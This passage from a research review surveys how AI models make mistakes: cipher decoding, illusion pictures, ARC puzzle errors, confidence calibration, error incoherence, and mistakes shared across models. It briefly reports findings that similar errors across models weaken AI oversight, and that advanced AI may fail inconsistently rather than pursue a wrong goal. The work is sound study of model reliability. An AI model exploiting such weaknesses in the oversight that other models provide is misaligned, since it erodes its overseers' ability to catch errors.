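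Tokenization does not explain every miscount. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that each form a single token, and both were right more than 99% of the time. The models therefore had some information about the letters in each token. Yet in one example, GPT-4 answered "30" when counting the letters in both a 30-letter string and a 29-letter string. The number 30 is much more common in ordinary text than 29.

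McCoy and colleagues had predicted this kind of mistake from the way language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting what text is likely to come next, so it should lean towards likely text even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how likely the output is in general. In a task with only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so the second should not matter. But a trained network is rarely that certain. Suppose it is decoding a message and is unsure whether a word is "dogs" or "they". The coded letters fit "dogs" three times as well, but "they" is 30 times as common in that position. Multiplying the two factors makes "they" ten times as likely as "dogs", so the network gives the wrong answer.

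McCoy and colleagues tested this with a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says. They made ordinary sentences less likely by replacing some words with unexpected ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. They then shuffled the words to make a third, very unlikely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most likely sentences correctly but only 13% of the least likely. Its wrong answers were often fluent, such as "Prophetic Users" for "Copyright Users".

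Task familiarity also mattered. People use rot-13 to hide spoilers online, while other shifts are rare. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

People also misread unusual words as common ones, so they too have some preference for likely text. But someone who can shift letters back by 13 places can also shift them by 12, and would be unlikely to turn a remark about planning into one about the apocalypse. The error is not human-like, but researchers understand its cause well enough to predict which messages will be difficult.

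Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, much higher than GPT-4's in both cases.

o1-preview also used more tokens of reasoning for unlikely answers. In another task, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words or, as a rare variant, from the second letters. It scored 100% and 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the rare variant. The same weakness can therefore remain after the mistakes have almost disappeared, and show up as extra work.

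The evidence on newer models is more indirect. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* found that recent models handled the same probability problem differently when its wording resembled common training material. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses the cipher to measure a model's default preferences. It asks the model which shift produced a message designed to contain no useful evidence, so the answers should reflect those preferences. Neither paper repeats the original decoding test, so the size of that gap in the models of late 2026 is uncertain.

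### Pictures that only resemble an illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length seem to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends. If a vision-language model answers that one line looks longer but both are equal, its answer sounds human. The model might have processed the lines somewhat as people do, or it might have matched the picture to a famous one and repeated what people usually write about it.

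*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) distinguished between these explanations using pictures that resemble well-known illusions but are not illusions. In one, the lines with arrowheads really do have very different lengths. In another, an ordinary duck replaces the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit. People have no difficulty with these pictures. Ullman made one for each of ten illusions and showed them to eight models.

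GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro did best on the real illusions, but all three also reported an illusion in most of the pictures that had none. Their answers to the real illusions therefore look more like recall of a familiar picture than like human perception. The other five models reported fewer false illusions but did poorly on simple questions, so their answers are harder to interpret.

Ullman also told the models that each picture was a visual illusion, and the three leading models then reported illusions in all or nearly all of the pictures that contained none. This result is weaker evidence because the instruction was false, and a trusting person might also start looking for an illusion.

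The results are also harder to interpret because the leading models reported illusions even in some very simple pictures, which Ullman had included only to check that the models could answer the basic questions. The wording of the questions may be partly responsible, since people seldom ask which of two lines is longer unless it is a trick question. Ten pictures of each kind are also too few to show which details trigger the mistake.

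In a larger test, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same. It used six illusions, each in its original form and in altered versions for which the textbook answer was wrong. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o3, gave the textbook answer to about 78% of the originals but were right on only 24% of the altered versions. Since the questions required a yes or no, the models must have given the textbook answer to most of the altered versions too, so changing the picture had almost no effect on their answers.

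### Familiar objects with one part changed

Vo and colleagues also asked the models to count parts of familiar things in altered images, which showed a puma with five legs, a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Missing an extra leg could be a human-like mistake, because people tend to overlook things they do not expect.

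| Pictures | Correct answers, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, all subjects | 100% |
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Altered logos | 6.1% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chessboards with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |

The models' 100% accuracy on the unaltered pictures is no evidence that they counted, because a model can answer that a puma has four legs without looking at its legs. Across all the altered pictures, including the illusions, about 76% of answers matched what prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest.

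Several further experiments suggest that expectation causes these errors. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. When they wrote the subject's name on the picture, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. The expectation need not come from training. The researchers invented the patterns in the grids, yet more than half of the wrong counts for the odd cell followed the pattern of the cells around it.

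The models' visual components seem to register the extra legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the component that first processes the picture, and it determined the number of legs with 95% accuracy. The rest of the model apparently did not use this information properly. The classifier may have relied partly on faint traces of the image editing, so the evidence is good but not conclusive. This result and the success of the spelling test both suggest that a model can give a wrong answer even when it has the relevant information.

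The mistake looks less human when the models are compared with people. People's scores ranged from about 45% to 96% across different time limits, and they counted the legs almost perfectly after two seconds. People may well miss an extra leg at a glance, but they can correct themselves by looking again. Telling the models to double-check their answers, or to rely only on the picture, barely helped. Even when asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models often answered yes for a five-legged animal. They answered such yes-or-no questions correctly for only about 25% of the altered pictures.

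Vo and colleagues found similar mistakes in GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models they tested. On part of the test, the accuracy of reasoning models rose to about 40% as they used more tokens, and then fell. The models set their own reasoning length, so the fall may just mean that they reasoned longest about the hardest pictures. When o4-mini could also crop and enlarge the pictures, its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time. But it used these tools on only about 30% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%.

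## Reconstructing the rules behind wrong puzzle answers

Vo and colleagues started with the hypothesis that expectation made models miscount legs, and they changed the pictures to test it. Researchers can also start from a wrong answer and look for a rule that would produce it. This is easiest when the task is to find and apply a rule, as in the puzzles in François Chollet's 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

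*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the puzzle format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours per cell. In the invented puzzle below, each grid is a single row, where G is grey, R is red and a dot is black.

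| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | G G · G | G G · R |
| Example 2 | G G G · G G | G G G · R R |
| Example 3 | G · G G G | R · G G G |
| Test | G G G · G · G G | ? |

The rule is to colour the shortest bar red, so the correct answer is G G G · R · G G. Someone who answers G G G · G · R R has probably coloured the rightmost bar, which works for the first two examples but not the third. The answer R R R · G · G G is harder to interpret, because the first bar is both the leftmost and the longest.

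A multiple-choice version with four options would allow only three wrong answers, all picked in advance by the test's designer. With ten colours, there are 100 million ways to fill in a row of eight cells, so a wrong answer that matches the output of a simple rule is unlikely to match it by coincidence.

Early comparisons suggested that only people's errors could be interpreted this way. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) found that people made careless slips, gave up, or produced near-misses that showed they had understood the idea. One person correctly copied an object into a rectangle but also deleted the original. The errors of GPT-4 and the best puzzle-solving programs of the time were "harder to categorize". *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) also describes human errors as structured and often interpretable. It was unclear whether the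 machines' errors followed no rules or followed rules that nobody had found yet.

### From a wrong answer to a program

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, automated the search for such rules. They used a small programming language with 160 operations on grids, such as finding objects, rotating them or changing their colour. In the invented puzzle, the correct program could have three lines: find the bars, pick the shortest, colour it red. The method then has four steps:

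1. Take a program for the correct rule. People had already written these for 400 puzzles, and a language model wrote 361 more.
2. Give a language model this program, the puzzle and a wrong answer. Ask it to replace a few lines so that the program produces that answer. It makes 15 attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight lines.
3. Apply the edits, delete any lines that no longer affect the result, and run each new program on the test grid.
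4. Keep the programs whose output matches the wrong answer.

Replacing "pick the shortest" with "pick the rightmost" would reproduce the first wrong answer above. Running the programs makes this method more trustworthy than asking a language model to explain a mistake, because a plausible explanation that produces a different grid fails the last step.

The human answers came from *H-ARC* (2024), a dataset of attempts by more than 1,700 people at 800 puzzles. LeGris and colleagues first removed answers that probably did not come from a wrong rule, such as blank grids, copies of a grid on the screen, and larger grids with only one or two wrong cells. The method exactly reproduced 42.7% of the remaining 7,402 wrong answers. The share rose to 49.1% when they allowed up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten or more cells, to account for slips of the mouse.

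A language model that has seen the wrong answer might tailor a program to fit it. LeGris and colleagues avoided this problem in another search, which tried more than 16 million single-line changes to the human-written programs without using the wrong answers to choose the changes. The changed programs reproduced 25.8% of the wrong answers to those puzzles, about half as many as the main method. This is good evidence that many human errors lie close to the correct rule.

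They then gave the 400 puzzles with human-written programs to two reasoning models that anyone can download, ten times each. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, lets users set how much it reasons before answering. In the table, the figures for people cover the same 400 puzzles, and the last two columns are percentages of the reproduced answers.

| Solver | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Rule fits some but not all examples | Rule unclassifiable |
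|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.4% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 33.6% | 9.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 33.0% | 9.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The method reproduced the most errors for the weakest setting, but those errors were not necessarily the most orderly. A weaker solver also fails on easier puzzles, which probably have shorter programs that a few edits can change completely. The figures also exclude responses without a usable grid, which made up 411 of GPT-OSS's 1,153 failures at high effort.

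### Patterns in the reconstructed rules

The rules behind wrong answers tended to be simpler than the correct ones. For people, the reconstructed programs were 19.1% shorter on average than the human-written originals. Because the method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, LeGris and colleagues repeated it with the correct answer as the target. This shortened programs by only 5.2%. For the models' errors, the reduction exceeded a similar baseline by 11.9 percentage points for Qwen and by 29.3 for GPT-OSS at low effort.

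The baseline may be too lenient, though. The original program already gives the correct answer, so the language model is unlikely to change much. Almost any edit that produces a different grid might remove more lines, even if nobody had a simpler rule in mind. A baseline made from arbitrary wrong grids would be a better test.

Some rules, like "colour the rightmost bar", fitted only part of the evidence. When a human rule fitted some examples but not others, it fitted the first one or more examples in 41.0% of cases and the last one or more in 17.0%. People may check a rule against the examples in order and stop too early, but LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers may also tend to put the simplest examples first.

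The researchers see these results as signs of "satisficing", or settling for a rule that is good enough. However, about three quarters of the reconstructed human rules fitted none of the examples. Someone who checked such a rule against even one example would have noticed that it failed. These people may have understood the correct rule and applied it badly, or used a different rule from the reconstructed one.

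To sort the errors by type, LeGris and colleagues had a language model compare each program with the correct one and choose among eight categories:

| Category | What went wrong | Example | Share of reproduced human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute misselection | Right operation, wrong property or value | Colouring the rightmost bar instead of the shortest | 45.2% |
| Partial program | Some steps are missing | Repeating a picture four times without rotating the copies | 11.9% |
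| Transformation misselection | Right target, wrong kind of operation | Recolouring an object instead of mirroring it | 10.8% |
| Scope restriction | Right operation on too few objects | Recolouring only some of the shapes | under 5% |
| Operator confusion | Right kind of operation, wrong version | Rotating anticlockwise instead of clockwise | under 5% |
| Sequencing | Right steps in the wrong order or on the wrong targets | Cropping and then rotating, instead of the reverse | under 5% |
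| Boundary precision | A small miscount | Drawing a line one cell too short | under 5% |
| Unclassifiable | No recognisable relation to the correct rule | An ad hoc rule | 22.3% |

Attribute misselection was also the most common error for every model. On the 56 puzzles where people and all model settings made errors, it accounted for 42.6% of GPT-OSS's errors at low effort and 61.6% at high effort. The share of unclassifiable errors fell as effort increased, as the earlier table shows. GPT-OSS has the same weights at every setting, so a network's errors can evidently become much harder to describe just because it reasons less. An error that looks arbitrary therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the puzzle in an alien way.

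### Similar kinds of error on different puzzles

People and models may make similar kinds of error, but often on different puzzles. Across the 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Whatever makes a puzzle hard for one model seems to make it hard for other models too, but to affect people much less.

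LeGris and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell whether an error came from a person or a model. The classifiers received only counts of the operations each program had gained or lost. Given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, they rated the model's error as more machine-like 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Model errors more often involved added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, while people more often skipped a step that draws or recolours something.

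The classifiers did better with the two weaker GPT-OSS settings (68% to 77%) than with the two settings that were more accurate than people (57% to 63%, not reliably better than guessing). The stronger settings made fewer errors, so the classifiers had about 200 to learn from for each, compared with more than 700 for each weaker setting. That difference could explain the gap, so these results don't establish that stronger models make more human-like errors.

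The method could also make people and models look more alike than they are, because Gemini models proposed and classified the programs for both groups. If Gemini is biased toward certain edits, those edits will appear in the reconstructed rules for both.

### Several rules for one answer

A program that reproduces an answer may not be the rule the solver used. The method found a median of two different programs for each wrong human grid it could reproduce. To measure how often it finds the right rule, LeGris and colleagues edited correct programs to make 148 wrong answers with known rules. When they allowed up to three edits, the method reproduced all but one of these answers, but it found the actual program only about two thirds of the time.

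In one puzzle, the correct rule expands single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour. A solver might leave the centre in its old colour because they recoloured only the background cells around it, or because they forgot to fill in the middle. Both mistakes produce the same grid, but the first counts as a scope restriction and the second as a partial program. Because of such cases, the assigned category was right for at most 76.4% of the test errors. The figure for real errors is probably lower, since most of the test errors needed only one edit, while the reproduced human errors needed nearly three on average.

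The search also starts from the correct program, so it can only find rules fairly close to it. Edits replace lines but never add any, so the method is likely to miss rules more complicated than the correct one. An error it cannot reproduce could still come from an elaborate rule, or from one that needs an operation the programming language lacks.

A stronger test would use a reconstructed program to predict the same solver's answer to a new grid. The human data for the 400 puzzles do not allow this, because participants attempted only one test grid per puzzle. The puzzles in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* might be suitable, since each rule comes with three test grids.

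### Right answers from unintended rules

Wrong answers to ARC puzzles are becoming rare. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry in this year's competition solved 91.25% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original puzzle set, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. But a solver can reach the right answer with a rule that the designers did not intend.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules by asking models to state the rule along with the answer. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 480 ConceptARC puzzles, which involve simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". The models received each puzzle either as a picture or as text that used a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule captured the intended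 idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit them.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of which digits happened to stand for the colours.

The table covers models with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. The last three columns are percentages of the correct answers. The human figures come from the 2023 study, in which people saw pictures. These figures leave out the 19% of rules that nobody could classify.

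| Solver | Input | Correct answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| o3 | Picture | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Picture | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
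| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Picture | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| People | Picture | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people might also have looked for patterns in the digits if they had seen them. But the digits can't fully explain the unintended rules, since o3 stated them almost as often when it saw pictures. The picture figures for Claude and Gemini are rough because each model solved only about 30 puzzles from pictures.

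A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's output grid in more than 90% of cases, whether or not the grid was right. This agreement makes the rules informative, but a model could choose a grid first and then describe it. The rules also varied somewhat when the same model repeated a puzzle.

Beger and colleagues found more direct evidence of reliance on digits in a small experiment that replaced each digit with a symbol such as "&" or "#". The puzzles were otherwise the same, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. The model may have used numerical patterns, or it may just have been more familiar with the usual format. Chollet and colleagues suspect that another model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, was familiar with the format, because it correctly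 called the digit 3 "green" although its instructions didn't mention colours.

The stated rules also suggest what the reconstructed programs may be missing. When o3 got a text puzzle wrong, its stated rule fitted every example but was not the intended rule 52.1% of the time. LeGris and colleagues found that only 1% to 7% of the programs reconstructed for their models' errors fitted every example. The models and puzzles differed, but a search that stays close to the correct program would probably miss rules like Claude's sorted digits.

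When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models often stated the right rule but gave the wrong answer. For example, o3 found the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%. Many of these failures seem to come from misreading the picture, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. Wang, Huang and colleagues found the same problem in the older GPT-4o in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025). They attributed 39 of its 44 errors on a set of small ARC-style puzzles to misreading the picture. They assigned each error to the earliest step that failed, so some of those 39 may have involved faulty reasoning too. When GPT-4o described each picture separately before solving the puzzle, its accuracy rose from 8% to 20%.

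When a solver misreads a picture, anyone who sees only the final grid could easily think the solver followed a strange rule. LeGris and colleagues gave their models text, which largely avoids this problem, but the people in their data worked from pictures and could have misread them.

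## How language model mistakes vary with difficulty, confidence and repetition

Looking for the rule behind a wrong answer only makes sense if mistakes follow a pattern, and Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that language models' mistakes mostly don't. People tend to go wrong at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make more, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders believe language models make mistakes at seemingly random times, on any topic, and with as much confidence as when they are right.

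The essay relies on examples, but researchers can test the claim by checking whether models make more errors on questions that people find hard, whether they are less confident when they are wrong, and whether they repeat the same mistake when they answer again.

### Errors on easy and hard questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as changing a schedule. They used a survey to estimate each question's difficulty, measured as the percentage of people expected to fail it. The estimate was 18% for unscrambling "efe" and 97% for a 16-letter anagram.

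All the models became less accurate as difficulty rose, but they also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues describe models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and then succeed when the user types "3913 + 92 =". Some of the mismatch between difficulty and accuracy may arise because the difficulty scale measures how hard people expect a question to be. For example, a short anagram is not necessarily easy for a model that receives tokens rather than individual letters.

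In a supplement, Zhou and colleagues give examples of similar failures in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though hand-picked examples cannot show how common the failures are. *BrainBench* (2026) gave eight newer Claude and GPT models 100 commonsense questions meant to be trivial for people. All eight models got the same ten questions right and the same three wrong in every run. No people took the test, so only the designers' judgment supports the claim that those three questions are easy.

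*The Shared Word* (2026) collected three human answers for each of 200 Dutch word puzzles. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles for which all three human answers were right and 17.8% of those for which all three were wrong. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles for which all three were wrong. Three answers are a rough measure of difficulty, since a puzzle that half of all people can solve has a one in eight chance of being missed by all three. Even so, human difficulty seems to remain a guide to which questions are harder for a model, but no longer to which ones the best models can solve.

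Language models' mistakes do seem to cluster by topic, contrary to the claim that they are spread evenly. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared models with five French speakers on the six trivia topics that models found hardest. People's accuracy declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models stayed close to guessing at every level. The models' consistently low accuracy is partly a result of choosing topics on which they did badly. But if mistakes were spread evenly, there would be no topics on which models fail even the beginner questions. The paper suggests that these topics may be rare in the models' training text.

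### Confidence in wrong answers

A model can be far too confident and still give useful confidence estimates if they are lower when it is wrong (say, 85%) than when it is right (say, 95%). *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found something like this with 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model's average estimate of its chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Still, when a solved conjecture was compared with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for uninformative estimates. The 71% figure is rough because there were only nine successes.

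In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident but right only 79% of the time. Their accuracy rose clearly with their confidence. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists had found in people by the 1970s.

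Michael and colleagues changed only the difficulty by asking the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given their sex and current age, and to estimate the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Overall, confidence was much closer to the score in models trained to reason, which had an average confidence of 53.5% and scored 54.2%. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5% and scored 52.8%.

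The resemblance to people is weak evidence that models and people share a process. Any system whose confidence changes less than its accuracy will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, however it produces that confidence.

Some newer models do about as well as a person. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, scored 15 models on 200 four-option questions. If p is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score is

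average of (p − y)².

Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses and always states 25% confidence will average 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and the one human tester 0.105, but five models did worse than the guesser. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can therefore improve its score by recognising this type of question, even if it can't tell its good calculations from its bad ones.

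On other tasks, confidence barely predicts whether a model is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five of six leading models was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies and found that they gave many wrong answers with high confidence, although the exact share depended on the scoring.

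People can also show that they don't know something by declining to answer. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 almost never declined, and that models generally did not decline more often as questions got harder. More recent models sometimes decline. On a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an overall score of 43. If that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered 24% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 9%.

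### The same wrong answer or a different one

Because the software picks tokens partly at random, a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct, and a model answers it 100 times. If a, b, c and d are the shares of the runs that end in each option, one can split the error into

bias² = ½ [(1 − a)² + b² + c² + d²]

variance = ½ [1 − a² − b² − c² − d²].

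Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from the average. The two add up to 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. The table shows four invented models:

| Answers in 100 runs | Share wrong | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence | Chance that two wrong answers match |
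|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 40 A, 60 B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 40 A, 20 B, 20 C, 20 D | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 32% |
| 90 A, 10 B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic version of this measure, but squared differences gave similar results. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times per question on science, general knowledge and programming tests. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also split each question's answers into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was more incoherent but about equally accurate.

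As Qwen3 models grew, their incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than steadily pursue a wrong goal.

High incoherence can mean either that a model's wrong answers are scattered or that it switches between the right answer and one recurring mistake. The model in the last row of the table always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, but its incoherence is 0.9 because it is usually right.

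Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong answers match, shown in the last column of the table. He ran two Qwen3 models eight times per problem with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Many of the individual differences were uncertain, but the pattern held when he used only problems on which the model had made at least two errors in both modes. Reasoning seems to make errors rarer and more repetitive, even if the longest attempts are the least consistent.

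A rule reconstructed from one wrong puzzle answer would be more convincing if the same answer appeared in further runs. In the second row, B keeps coming back, so it makes sense to look for a cause specific to B. In the third row, no rule leads to B in particular. The same weights also produce C and D, and a random choice early in the text may determine which one appears. Only the proportions are stable, so an observer could predict that the model will fail in about 60 of 100 runs, but not which wrong answer will come next.

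Some of the variation may still have an unnoticed cause. On the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues put different worked examples in the prompt for each run, and a model's answer might depend systematically on which examples it was given.

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question in several ways and combining the answers. This reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several runs of o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of runs while bias stayed the same. Averaging would never correct the model in the first row. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors in which a model gives the same wrong answer in every run stay as common or become more common as models grow.

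### Mistakes that many models share

Asking several models offers limited protection against mistakes, because different models often make the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that two models that both missed a four-option question usually chose the same wrong option. The researchers also compared 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

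In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined how the similarity of models' mistakes changes with capability. Their measure corrects for accuracy, as error consistency does, but also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

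Faulty answer keys might explain some of the mistakes that models appear to share. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will be marked as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often as models improve. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same "wrong" answer, which could be a shared misconception or an error in the key.

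Shared mistakes limit how much voting among models can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that shortfall may come from weaker models outvoting stronger ones.

None of this makes the mistakes human-like. Models share training text, ways of splitting words and training methods, any of which can lead many models to make an error that people would not. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from puzzles in which solvers must find words that meet spelling constraints. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them over 92% of the time, even though the words are plainly in their vocabulary. Puzzle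 difficulty was also more closely correlated between models (0.457) than between any model and people, though the two comparisons used somewhat different scores. Missing "papa" therefore looks random to a human observer but is predictable from other models' errors.

### What people expect after seeing one answer

A language model's mistakes can look random because people expect the wrong pattern. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly paired questions, participants did not revise their estimate. The revisions they did make were predictable enough for a small language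 model to learn the pattern.

The generalisations often failed. Llama 2 70B, for example, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

A more capable model can do more harm than a weaker one. Suppose two models know arithmetic, and one also knows advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People who see that model solve an advanced problem may trust it with basic ones, while nobody asks the weaker model about calculus. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this when they compared eight models. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on an answer, but worst when they needed 99%. The evidence is thin, because the scores at 99% ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from predicted beliefs, not people's own estimates.

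Other experiments suggest why people misjudge models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than generative AI's.

Language models' mistakes cluster by topic and difficulty and recur across runs and models, so Schneier and Sanders are wrong that the mistakes lack order. They are partly right about confidence, which helps predict whether an answer is correct for some models and tasks but not for others. Their best-supported point is the practical warning that success on a hard question is poor evidence that a model will get an easier one right.

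## Tracing mistakes to computations inside the network

A wrong answer that a model gives repeatedly probably has a specific cause, but the answers alone rarely show what it is. Researchers can look for it inside the network, because software lets them read every intermediate number, change some of them and rerun the rest of the computation. Plaut and Shallice did a crude version of this when they removed units from their reading networks. More recent studies change particular components and predict which answer should result.

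### From a wrong answer to a suspected cause

Researchers start by finding features that are active when the network makes the mistake. They then propose a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation, such as recognising a written word and raising the score of the matching label. To test the proposal, they suppress one of the components, or replace its output with the output it gives for a different input, and let the later layers run as usual. The most useful measurement is normally the change in

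gap = score of the wrong answer − score of the right answer.

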